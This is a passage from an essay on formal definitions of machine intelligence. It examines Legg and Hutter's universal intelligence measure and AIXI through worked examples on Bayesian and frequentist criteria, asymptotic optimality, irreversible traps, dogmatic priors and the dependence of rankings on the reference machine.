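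A defender can answer that a definition should not change whenever someone makes a discovery. If it did, two evaluators with different evidence might rank the same agents differently, whereas Υ gives them the same ranking if they agree on a reference machine. This demand is reasonable, but it has little to do with an evaluator's ignorance, which justifies counting only the worlds that the evidence leaves open.

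### Strange worlds and success by definition

A recurring objection is that an agent's behaviour in bizarre worlds seems irrelevant to its intelligence. Legg and Hutter's weights give little importance to any one elaborate fantasy world, but they don't favour familiar worlds either. The environments with the most weight are usually very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and gets a reward each time it changes its choice. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one.

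These games are relevant because they test particular abilities. The simple table-keeping learner can't master the first game because it doesn't connect its current action with its previous one, though a version with a longer memory can. The slide requires an agent to give up a reward now for a larger one a step later. Memory and planning are useful almost everywhere, including on Earth. But if the games matter only as evidence of such abilities, someone ought to check how well success in them predicts success in the situations people care about.

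How far a definition may depart from ordinary judgement depends on its purpose. Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who described how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. People once counted whales and seals as fish until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. Carnap wanted a new concept to be exact, fruitful and simple, and to fit most of the cases the old one covered. Υ is certainly exact. It is harder to tell whether it fits old usage, because it ranks simple programs in a sensible order but nobody knows how it would rank two people. Chen expects "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for people as for AI systems.

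One user in an online forum discussion of Legg and Hutter's definition complained that it makes intelligence good for an agent by definition. The user wanted it to be an empirical question whether more intelligence helps in the situations that naturally arise in the real world. Suppose an agent that thinks a little finds a plan worth 10 points, a second that thinks more finds one worth −10, and a third that thinks still more finds one worth 20. If every environment worked this way, the definition would rank the second agent last, even if it ran the same program as the first with more computing power.

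Another user replied that no reasonable set of environments would all work this way unless the extra computing power really did make the agent think badly, in which case one should accept that the agent had become less intelligent. The first user gave a more realistic case, in which an agent gains others' trust by proving that it is not very clever. It seems odd to call this agent more intelligent because its limitations brought it success. Both users thought a definition based on mental processes such as planning and abstraction could be useful, and Block's argument also suggests such a definition.

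The complaint counts more against the actual-universe criterion than against Υ. If an agent's intelligence is its value in the actual environment, then by definition a more intelligent agent does better here. Υ guarantees only that the more intelligent agent does better in the weighted average. That agent may not do better in our world, and in the case of A and B it did not.

### The demon's victim

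Philosophers have had a similar dispute about justified belief. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. Defenders of this view, called reliabilism, have to specify where the process must be reliable.

Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised the difficulty in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983) by imagining the victim of a deceiving demon. The victim has the same experiences as an ordinary person and reasons just as carefully, but the demon makes nearly all the victim's beliefs false. The victim's methods are unreliable in the victim's own world, yet the beliefs seem as justified as an ordinary person's. Goldman had considered the reverse case, in which a kind demon arranges the world so that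 wishful thinking usually turns out right.

One solution is to require reliability in our actual world, whichever world the believer lives in. Another, from Goldman's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), is to judge methods by their reliability in "normal worlds", which fit our general beliefs about what sorts of things exist and happen in the actual world. The last column of the table shows where these two solutions differ.

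| Where the method must be reliable | Careful victim of a demon | Wishful thinker with a kind demon | Careful people, if a demon secretly deceives all of us |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The believer's own world | Not justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Our actual world | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Normal worlds | Justified | Not justified | Justified |

The player who sensibly says "yes" to the 13th note and gets shot is much like the demon's victim, and the player who survives by failing to notice the pattern resembles the wishful thinker. In both disputes, people are reluctant to call a good method bad just because the world makes it fail. An evaluator could respect this reluctance without counting every computable environment by testing agents only in normal worlds, those that fit what people generally believe about ours. This is close to what the forum user wanted.

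Such a compromise has the same problems as the normal worlds approach, which Goldman abandoned in *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988). He did so partly because he could not say which general beliefs should define normal worlds. Even once those beliefs were chosen, very different worlds might fit them.

The comparison has limits, because justification and intelligence serve different purposes. Calling a belief justified partly means that the believer has done nothing wrong, which is true of the demon's victim. People who ask how intelligent a machine is often want to know what it will achieve, not whether its failures are excusable. Reliabilists also judge methods by a single goal, true belief, and usually ask only whether a method is reliable enough, while ranking agents by intelligence requires combining their success at many different goals.

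Agent A may also differ from the demon's victim. Careful reasoning can't save the victim, because the demon controls all the evidence. But success is possible in the third environment, since B earns the full reward there while A earns a tenth of it. The values in the table don't show whether A reasoned well from unlucky starting assumptions or is bad at what that environment requires.

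## Bayesian averages and frequentist criteria

Statisticians often face much the same problem as someone choosing between A and B. They compare methods that do well under some conditions and badly under others, usually without knowing which conditions hold. Statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two main ways of comparing the methods.

Suppose a statistician tosses a coin four times to estimate its chance of landing heads. One method is to answer with the share of tosses that landed heads. Another is to always answer 1/2, whatever the tosses show. The usual score is the expected squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the true chance, averaged over the possible results of the four tosses. If the coin is fair, the first method has an expected squared error of 0.0625 and the second has an error of zero. If the coin lands heads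 90% of the time, the first method's error is 0.0225 and the second's is 0.16.

A Bayesian gives each possible truth a prior probability, which is its probability before the tosses, and compares the average errors. If 95% of coins are fair and the rest land heads 90% of the time, the lazy method has an average error of 0.008, against about 0.06 for counting. A frequentist uses no prior and looks at the error for each possible coin separately. One frequentist standard is the worst case, which is 0.0625 for counting and 0.25 for the lazy method (when the coin has two heads). Another is how the error changes as the number of tosses grows. It shrinks to zero for every coin with counting but never improves with the lazy method.

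### Υ as a Bayesian average

Υ has the Bayesian form. Environments take the place of coins, agents take the place of estimation methods, and the universal prior supplies the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make this explicit by merging all the environments into a single mixture, written ξ, in which each environment counts according to its weight. An agent's Υ is then simply its value in the mixture:

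Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π,μ) = V(π,ξ)

Someone can use this formula without believing that each weight is the chance that its environment is real, and the calculation is the same either way.

A frequentist would compare agents A and B in each of the three environments without using the weights. A's lowest value is 0.1 and B's is 0.4, so B offers the better guarantee. This argument for B doesn't depend on knowing that the third environment is the real one, or on caring more about the real one than about the others.

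### Success rates and guarantees

People use "frequentist" for two criteria that are easy to confuse. One is a success rate over situations that really occur, such as the share of a surgeon's patients who recovered. The other is a level of performance that the agent is guaranteed to reach whichever environment is the true one.

Only the success rate is limited to actual events. A guarantee covers every environment in some class, at most one of which is real. If the class contained only the actual environment, the guarantee would be trivial to achieve, because the best agent would have the right actions built in, like the agent hard-wired for one maze. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, regards building the true probabilities into a predictor or an agent as "in some sense cheating". A guarantee that rewards learning therefore has to cover environments that don't exist.

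Using a frequentist criterion is therefore not the same as judging an agent in the actual universe. Frequentist guarantees require counterfactual environments, and an evaluator who cares only about the actual universe may still have to use a Bayesian average over the worlds consistent with the evidence.

| Criterion | What the evaluator has to choose or know | Do unreal environments count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
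| Υ | A reference machine, which fixes the prior | Yes |
| Guarantee | A class of environments | Yes |
| Success rate | A group of real situations | No |
| Value in the actual environment | The actual environment | No |

### A choice that cannot be undone

Legg uses an example from Hutter to show why guarantees are difficult. An agent must open one of two unmarked doors. Behind one is heaven, where it gets plentiful rewards, and behind the other is hell, where it never gets any. It can't go back. An agent that knows the environment chooses heaven, but one that has to learn from experience can't find out which door is which until it has opened one.

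Say that heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, and that the prior gives a probability of 0.8 to heaven being on the left.

| How the agent chooses | Value if heaven is on the left | Value if heaven is on the right | Bayesian average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Left with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

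More generally, an agent that goes left with probability p has an average of 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest when p is 1. Its worst case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 1/2. A Bayesian therefore always goes left, and a frequentist who wants the best guarantee tosses a coin. The guarantee concerns only the odds, since an agent that tosses the coin still ends up in hell half the time.

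Which choice does better in reality depends on where the prior of 0.8 came from. If many agents face such doors and heaven is on the left in 80% of cases, always going left succeeds 80% of the time and tossing a coin succeeds about 50% of the time. If heaven is on the left in only 20% of cases, always going left succeeds 20% of the time, and tossing a coin still succeeds about 50% of the time. Tossing a coin would be foolish for someone with good evidence for the prior, but it makes more sense for someone who picked the prior for mathematical convenience.

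A single irreversible choice can also dominate an average. Leike and Hutter construct a prior with 99.9% of its weight on one environment with such a choice. Agents then score above 0.999 if they pick the right door and below 0.001 if they pick the wrong one, and their other abilities hardly affect the score.

Guarantees become weaker as the class of environments grows. If ten such choices in a row must all be right, and there are no clues, no agent can guarantee more than 1/1,024. Over all computable environments, no agent can guarantee anything, because the class includes a hell in which every action earns 0. One can try to correct for hopeless environments by measuring regret, the difference between an agent's value and the highest value possible in the same environment. In an inescapable hell, every agent's regret is zero. But with enough such choices in a row, some environment brings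 any given agent's regret arbitrarily close to 1, so the worst-case regret is the same for all agents. An agent fails a weaker test only if some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent passes this test, so it can't separate agents either.

### Why prediction is easier than action

A high average doesn't guarantee good performance in the real environment. Suppose the real environment has a share w of the total weight, and another agent does better there than AIXI. Since AIXI has the highest average, its weighted advantage across the other environments must be at least as large as its weighted shortfall in the real one. Values lie between 0 and 1, so that advantage is at most 1 − w, and the other agent's lead in the real environment is at most (1 − w)/w. If w is 0.8, the lead is at most 0.25. If w is 0.5 or less, the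 limit is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the lead, which can never exceed 1.

For prediction, Solomonoff proved something far better in 1978. His predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones from an unknown computable source μ, and uses the universal prior to estimate the probability that the next bit is 0. Let S(t) be the expected squared difference between its estimate and the true probability at step t. In the form that Legg gives, Solomonoff's theorem is:

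S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ)

If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected squared errors add up to less than 35, even over an infinite sequence. The expected squared error therefore exceeds 0.01 at fewer than 3,500 steps.

The proof depends on the true source being part of the mixture, with a weight of 2^(-K(μ)). The mixture therefore gives any string of bits at least 2^(-K(μ)) times the probability that the true source gives it. If the predictor kept making large errors, the probability it gave to the observed bits would eventually fall below that limit. The theorem uses the negative base-2 logarithm of the weight, so even a weight as small as 2^(-100) appears in it only as the number 100.

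Solomonoff's method is Bayesian, but his theorem is a frequentist guarantee because it holds for every computable source. So for prediction, a good average over possible worlds ensures good performance in the actual world, if that world is computable.

No such theorem holds for action. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, and loses only one step when it is wrong. But an agent sees only the results of the action it chose, and a wrong action may lose it every later step as well, as with the two doors.

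Even when agents can recover from every mistake, they may learn very slowly. Legg imagines a row of about a million buttons, only one of which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it. Specifying the right button takes 20 bits. Solomonoff's predictor would have a total error of at most 7 on a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, but an agent that tries the buttons one at a time makes about half a million wrong presses on average. No general agent can avoid this, so Legg does not count it as a flaw in AIXI. If K is the complexity in bits, the bound on total error in prediction grows in proportion to K, while the number of mistakes in action can grow in proportion to 2^K.

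### Agents that stop exploring

A fair guarantee has to give the agent time to learn. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such guarantees. Both compare, at each step, the reward the agent can expect from then on with the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps so far does. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

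Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and extended the result to agents with any other fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance trying new things and using what they know in a principled way.

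A simplified version of an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early. The agent has two buttons, "up" and "down". In a plain world, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives nothing. A generous world is the same, except that the sixth consecutive press of down, and every press of down after that, gives a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

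Always pressing up is worth 0.5 in both worlds. Pressing down six times as a test, and then using whichever button gives more reward, is worth about 0.37 in the plain world and 0.77 in the generous one. A Bayesian agent therefore runs the test only if it gives the generous world a probability above about one third. At 10%, the test has an average value of only 0.41, so the agent presses up. Pressing up gives the same reward in both worlds, so the agent never learns which world it is in and presses up for ever, even if it is in the generous world.

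This example needs only two deterministic worlds, and the agent considers both possible. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that Bayesian agents don't always become optimal, even in a finite class of deterministic environments to which they give positive weights. The agent did nothing wrong by the Bayesian criterion, since at 10% the test was a bad bet, but that doesn't help an agent that lives in the generous world.

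Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments if a program can calculate how later rewards shrink. In the two-button example, an agent that never stops testing long runs of down keeps losing value in the plain world, so its gap never settles at zero. If it stops these tests after some step T, there is another computable world in which long runs of down become worthwhile only after T. The agent gets the same rewards there as in the plain world, so it never discovers the change.

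No deterministic computable agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such agent, one can write an environment that runs the agent's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent gets no reward at any step, although a reward of 1 was always available. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether programs that use random numbers could do better.

### Agents that keep exploring

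Uncomputable agents can do better than AIXI by this standard. Lattimore and Hutter designed one that resembles AIXI but explores more. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments if rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. They also prove that no agent succeeds under some other ways of discounting, in which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a later agent by Lattimore that adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in environments that involve chance as well as deterministic ones, whatever the reference machine.

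*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. It then updates the probabilities and picks again. With a 10% probability for the generous world, it would run the test after about ten picks on average. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents act on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence still allows. Such an agent would press down six times at the start and learn whether it is in the generous world. Sunehag and Hutter prove that optimistic agents become optimal in any finite class of environments and in some infinite ones.

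These results give a practical reason to consider counterfactual environments. If the actual world belongs to the class, an agent with such a guarantee will eventually do about as well as its situation allows, or at least do so on average, even if nobody knows beforehand which member of the class is the actual world.

Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as its situation allows. Once an agent has opened the wrong door, no agent could do better from there, so the gap is zero. Every agent in the two-door example is therefore asymptotically optimal, including those in hell. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning agents in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

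The criterion can even encourage such mistakes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, explains that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The criterion also sets no deadline, so an agent could behave badly for a trillion years and still meet it.

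In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader suggested going back to Bayesian agents, which don't explore when the risk is too great. The reply was that almost any behavior is optimal for a Bayesian with some universal prior, so Bayesian optimality alone doesn't determine how much an agent will explore or learn. Learning trades off against safety, and a Bayesian agent may not strike the right balance. The paper itself suggests that researchers may need a theory of "parenting" for artificial agents, which might let an agent learn about danger from someone who already knows about it.

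Bayesian and frequentist criteria conflict much less when mistakes can be undone. Legg reports Hutter's theorem that if at least one agent learns to behave optimally in every environment in a class, a Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class does too. The theorem applies, for example, to a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any earlier state, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on. An agent that looks further ahead loses relatively less by exploring. If rewards in the two-button example are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step instead of 0.95, six wasted presses matter so little that the Bayesian agent runs the test even if it gives the generous world a probability of only 1%. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it includes the two-door example. Presumably, no class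 in which death is permanent meets it either.

### Does the real world present every kind of problem?

In August 2011, several researchers argued on a mailing list about what AIXI's optimality means for the real world. Laurent Orseau, who had proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, still thought that computable agents would do much worse than AIXI in reality. Brandon Rohrer disagreed, arguing that the problems in the physical world aren't an even sample of all possible problems, and may be only an infinitesimal part of them. Another agent could then far outperform AIXI on those problems. Rohrer thought people might still call this agent general if it could do everything that humans do or need done.

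Orseau replied that people in our world can build computers, which can run nearly any environment. The exceptions are environments too complex for the available memory, and these have little weight in the prior. He concluded that the share of problems found in our world is probably not infinitesimal. Rohrer conceded the point if the real world includes the computers people create.

He may have conceded too much. Orseau showed that our world could present nearly any problem, but a success rate depends on how often it presents each one. People could program a computer to reward an agent for alternating between two buttons, but they more often want an agent to drive a car or answer letters. Even if they ran a great variety of environments, there is no reason to expect each one's frequency to be close to 2^(-K). Orseau's argument does help someone who wants a guarantee, because if almost any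 problem could turn up, an agent that can handle only the usual ones is a risk.

Orseau also argued that a head start in knowledge wouldn't help AIXI's rivals for long. He thought AIXI could infer a great deal about classical mechanics from a single throw of a die and would catch up "in no time". Rohrer answered that his intuition differed, but that he gave it little weight because he had no empirical evidence for it. Solomonoff's theorem gives Orseau some support on prediction, since knowledge that shortens the description of the world by 1,000 bits can reduce the theorem's limit on total error by only about 350. But when an agent must choose actions, 20 bits of knowledge can avoid half a million presses in the row of a million buttons, and a single bit determines the outcome at the two doors.

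Sun Yi, a researcher at IDSIA, asked what connects the theory to reality. He noted that probability theory relies on the assumption that events with a very low probability are unlikely to happen. Without it, the mathematics would have no consequences for real dice. He wanted an equally clear assumption that would let someone conclude that if agent A has beaten agent B on a finite set of tests, A will probably beat B on the rest.

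Sun accepted that assuming a computable environment is enough for Solomonoff's ideal predictor, though he added that no agent inside the environment can verify that assumption. He saw a greater problem with computable agents, the only ones anyone can build and test. He cited results by Legg showing that even in a simple world there is no general guarantee of how well such agents will perform, and that beyond a certain point mathematicians can't analyse them. Evaluators therefore have to rely on experiments, and an experiment needs an assumption about which other situations resemble the ones tested.

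### Choosing which real situations to count

Success rates also depend on such an assumption, because every real situation belongs to many groups. A chess program's next game might belong to the group of all chess games, but also to games against grandmasters, games played as Black, and games played on a Tuesday. The program may have a different success rate in each group, and the facts alone don't determine which rate measures its ability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

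Narrowing the group until it matches the situation exactly doesn't solve the problem. If every detail is included, each situation happens only once, and the success rate is either 0% or 100%. Agents are then judged only by the actual outcome, so the lottery winner and the agent hard-wired for one maze both rate as highly intelligent. If the group is widened to include everything that ever happens, one has to decide, for example, whether a chess game counts as one situation or as 40 separate moves. An agent that acts for years also influences which situations it meets, so a cautious one may have an excellent success rate because it avoids difficult situations.

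Grouping can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two chess programs have each played 1,000 games with the following results.

| Opponents | Wins by program C | Wins by program D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 882 of 900 (98%) | 99 of 100 (99%) |
| Grandmasters | 10 of 100 (10%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| All games | 892 of 1,000 (89%) | 369 of 1,000 (37%) |

C has by far the higher success rate over all the games actually played, but D did better against both beginners and grandmasters. Most people would call D the better player, because C leads only as a result of facing easier opponents. To correct for this, one can compare how the programs would do against the same mixture of opponents. If each program kept its success rates against beginners and grandmasters but faced equal numbers of both, C would win 54% of its games and D about 65%. Neither program faced such a mixture, so even the comparison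 that best fits the real games depends on hypothetical ones.

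## How the environments are weighted, and whether the weights can be fitted to our world

Chess programs C and D could swap ranks because they had faced different mixtures of opponents. Υ gives every agent the same mixture of environments, but someone still has to choose that mixture. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the choice of reference machine fixes all the weights. They conceded that changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, and later work showed that it can produce almost any ranking.

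### Changing the reference machine

Agents A and B scored 0.328 and 0.206 when the three environments took 2, 3 and 5 bits to describe. Suppose an engineer builds a new machine from the old one. If its program is the single bit 1, the new machine runs the third environment. If the program begins with three zeros, the machine drops them and runs the rest as the old machine would. It never finishes on any other program. The first two environments now take 5 and 6 bits, and the third takes 1.

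| Environment | Value of A | Value of B | Weight on the old machine | Weight on the new machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

With the new weights, A scores about 0.091 and B about 0.522. Neither agent has changed in any way.

The general construction comes from Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. One picks any computable environment μ and puts enough zeros in front of the old programs to push the total weight of everything else below some small number ε. On the resulting machine, every agent's score satisfies:

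V(π,μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π,μ)/2 + ε

With 20 zeros, the other environments together weigh at most about one millionth, so an agent's universal intelligence is half its value in a single environment, plus a negligible remainder.

If the actual universe is computable, some reference machine could put nearly all the weight on the actual environment μ*, and Υ would then rank agents almost exactly as the actual-universe criterion does. Nobody could build that machine, because it would need a complete program for the world. Its possibility still matters to the dispute, because it shows that the formula alone doesn't make Υ a measure of breadth. Breadth depends on the choice of reference machine, and a different choice could make Υ a measure of skill at tic-tac-toe.

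Legg and Hutter's limit on how much K can change is little help here, because a change of a few bits can easily reverse a ranking. In the example, the old programs grew by only three bits. For Solomonoff's predictor, three extra bits raise the limit on total error by about 1, because the theorem contains K itself. Υ instead contains 2^(-K), so three extra bits cut an environment's weight to an eighth, and losing four bits multiplied the third environment's weight by 16.

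### Machines that favour a chosen agent

Hibbard's machine favours one environment. Leike and Hutter showed how to favour one agent. They start with any rule that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", and design an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent obeys the rule. The first time the agent breaks it, all rewards stop for ever. If ν is this punishing environment, the new mixture is:

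ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Suppose ε is 0.01. An agent that uses the new mixture as its prior considers the punishing environment 100 times as probable as the ordinary mixture. Both give the same observations while the agent obeys, so it never gets evidence against the threat. Breaking the rule would end all reward with about 99% probability, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01 even if it would otherwise succeed perfectly. AIXI obeys as long as obeying is worth more than that. Leike and Hutter call the new mixture a dogmatic prior because fear of hell, where there is no reward, keeps the agent following an arbitrary ideology.

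A dogmatic machine can be designed to bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as desired. That maximum may be low, though, because the threat also limits every other agent's score.

AIXI can also get almost the lowest possible score on an ordinary machine if its own prior is dogmatic about a terrible rule, because it will follow that rule. Leike and Hutter give the example of a rule that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about it does worse than tossing a coin.

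An AIXI with an ordinary prior also does badly if the evaluator puts 99% of the weight on an environment with two doors, where the door AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever and the other leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that opens the other door scores at least 0.99, even if it acts foolishly afterwards.

For agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps, some machine even gives every agent the same score. If there are two possible actions, each program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the two actions at every step whose bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the environment in effect receives coin tosses whatever the agent does.

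Leike and Hutter also use tailor-made environments to prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If a rival ever acts differently from the agent, some "buddy environment" reproduces the history up to that moment, then gives full reward forever for the agent's action and none for any other, so the rival does worse there.

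Hibbard's construction can then put half the total weight on that buddy environment. So if two deterministic agents ever act differently after the same history, their ranking depends on how the environments are weighted. One reference machine ranks the first agent higher, and another ranks the second higher.

Leike and Hutter reasonably regard their machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translation programs to and from some trusted machine may not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs, and a translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the rule, which can be as short as "do nothing". The requirement also assumes that someone has already chosen the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by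 Markus Müller to avoid this assumption. He imagined machines simulating one another at random, with short translators the most likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, were more hopeful. They expected AIXI to score high on any machine if agents could, as Legg and Hutter had suggested, practise on sample environments before the test. An ordinary AIXI would learn from practice about a trap at the first step, but practice would do little for a dogmatic AIXI because it would keep obeying its rule, at least while the rule brought in some reward.

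### Equal weights and harder environments

Equal weights, a seemingly neutral alternative, can make it impossible to distinguish between agents. They can't be assigned to infinitely many environments, but a finite collection might be more realistic anyway, since Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information. He considered environments with a limited number of possible states, gave the same weight to all those with the same number, and required that no environment ever return to an earlier state. He proved that under these conditions every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, every agent scores 0.5, regardless of ability.

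Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each gives a reward of either 1 or 0. There are four possible arrangements, and each button gives 1 in two of them. The next step brings a new state with its own four arrangements, each of which occurs equally often with each of the earlier ones. An agent that has seen the left button give 1 has therefore learned nothing about what that button will give next.

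The proof depends on the ban on repeated states, because an agent could otherwise return to a state and use what it had learned there. Hibbard argues that the ban is less artificial than it looks, since the second law of thermodynamics stops the physical universe from repeating a state exactly. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. His conclusion supports Legg and Hutter's decision to favour regular worlds, but not their particular weights, because many other weightings also favour regular worlds.

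Hibbard also doubted that simple environments should count most. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, programs are possible answers, and Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short ones. But Υ uses programs as questions, and longer programs tend to be harder questions, so arguably they deserve more weight. Hibbard kept this argument in the shorter published version but mentioned that the reviewers had discouraged it.

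Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues make a similar complaint in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011). A very simple program can outperform the smartest human in many simple tasks, so a total dominated by such tasks could rank the program higher. They mention two possible remedies. An evaluator could leave out all tasks below some minimum complexity, but the minimum would be arbitrary. Alternatively, the evaluator could define intelligence as the highest complexity at which an agent still does significantly better than chance.

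The direction of the weights affects A's and B's scores. If the first and third environments swap their original weights, A scores about 0.15 and B about 0.32. Over infinitely many environments, the weights can't keep rising, because their total must be finite. Hibbard can let them rise only because his collection stops at a maximum size, which someone has to choose. Very complex environments can also be easy to do well in.

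### Building the world into the machine

If every weighting favours some environments over others, we could choose one that favours environments like ours. Hibbard proposed replacing the abstract reference machine with an ordinary programming language that has numbers and arithmetic built in. Physical quantities are mostly numerical, and people predict new situations from similar ones they have seen. In short programs that use numbers, similar actions usually have similar results, so an agent could learn in the same way. Hibbard also set a minimum program length to prevent a few very short programs from dominating the score.

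Legg and Veness discuss the same choice more generally. A machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, favours environments that are easy to describe with lists. A very simple machine favours small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. A complex machine might favour bizarre worlds, so they recommend that any complex machine closely resemble the structure of the real world. Υ would then become a simulated version of reality, with each challenge as likely as it is in real life. A compromise might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

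Here one of the inventors of Υ comes close to the critics' position, at least for systems intended for the real world. He and Veness are still describing an ensemble criterion, because the simulation would contain many situations that never arise. They mention a practical drawback, which is that such machines are far harder to develop, and they chose a very simple one for their own tests.

Legg had suggested another way to include the world in June 2007. The evaluator would keep an ordinary machine but measure complexity relative to a database of world knowledge, W, such as Wikipedia. The weight of an environment becomes:

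2^(-K(μ|W))

K(μ|W) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ when given W as input. Suppose a realistic driving environment takes 100,000 bits to describe, and 90,000 of them concern roads, cars and traffic law that W already covers. Given W, the program needs only 10,000 bits, so the environment's weight increases by a factor of 2^90,000.

Even after this increase, the driving environment weighs only 2^(-10,000). A two-button game with a 10-bit description still weighs about one thousandth, because access to an encyclopedia doesn't make simple games harder to describe. Conditioning on knowledge raises the weight of realistic environments relative to others with descriptions of similar length, but the simplest games still dominate the score. An encyclopedia also contains the plots of novels, so it shortens the descriptions of fictional worlds too. Legg remarked that someone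 who wants a measure for human-sized things on Earth may not want a universal one.

### Updating the weights on evidence

Evidence can lower weights as well as raise them. The online forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that Υ tests agents even in worlds that people know to be inconsistent with our universe. That may not matter for an agent that plays arbitrary games on a computer. But to find out how powerful an agent will be in this universe, the post recommends replacing the prior with the posterior, meaning the weights that result from updating the prior on data from our universe. If D is the data and P(D|μ) is the probability that environment μ would produce them, the new weight of μ is:

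w(μ|D) = 2^(-K(μ)) P(D|μ) ÷ Σ 2^(-K(ν)) P(D|ν)

The sum runs over every environment ν in the collection, so the new weights add up to 1. Suppose the data have probability 0.01 in the first two environments of the original example and 0.9 in the third.

| Environment | Prior weight | Probability of the data | Product | Posterior weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.078 |
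| Second | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.039 |
| Third | 0.03125 | 0.9 | 0.028125 | 0.882 |

A now scores about 0.19 and B about 0.94. A second, independent batch of data with the same probabilities would move the scores to about 0.101 and 0.999. As evidence accumulates, they approach 0.1 and 1.0, the agents' values in the third environment. The ensemble criterion therefore approaches the actual-universe criterion, provided the real environment is in the collection and can be distinguished from the others by the evidence.

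Evidence also reduces the influence of the reference machine. After the first batch of data, A scores about 0.10 and B almost 1 under the altered machine's weights of 1/32, 1/64 and 1/2. The two machines ranked the agents' intelligence differently before the data, but now give the same ranking. A batch that is 90 times as probable in one environment as in another offsets a difference of about 6.5 bits in program length. If a machine makes the wrong environment's program 1,000 bits shorter than the right one's, it takes about 154 such batches to offset the difference.

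Past evidence cannot distinguish between worlds that have agreed on everything so far. A world exactly like ours until gravity fails next Tuesday fits all the data as well as ours does. Only the prior gives it less weight, because the exception takes extra bits to describe. This is a proper use of Occam's razor, and even a firm supporter of the actual-universe criterion needs something like it to predict how an agent will do tomorrow.

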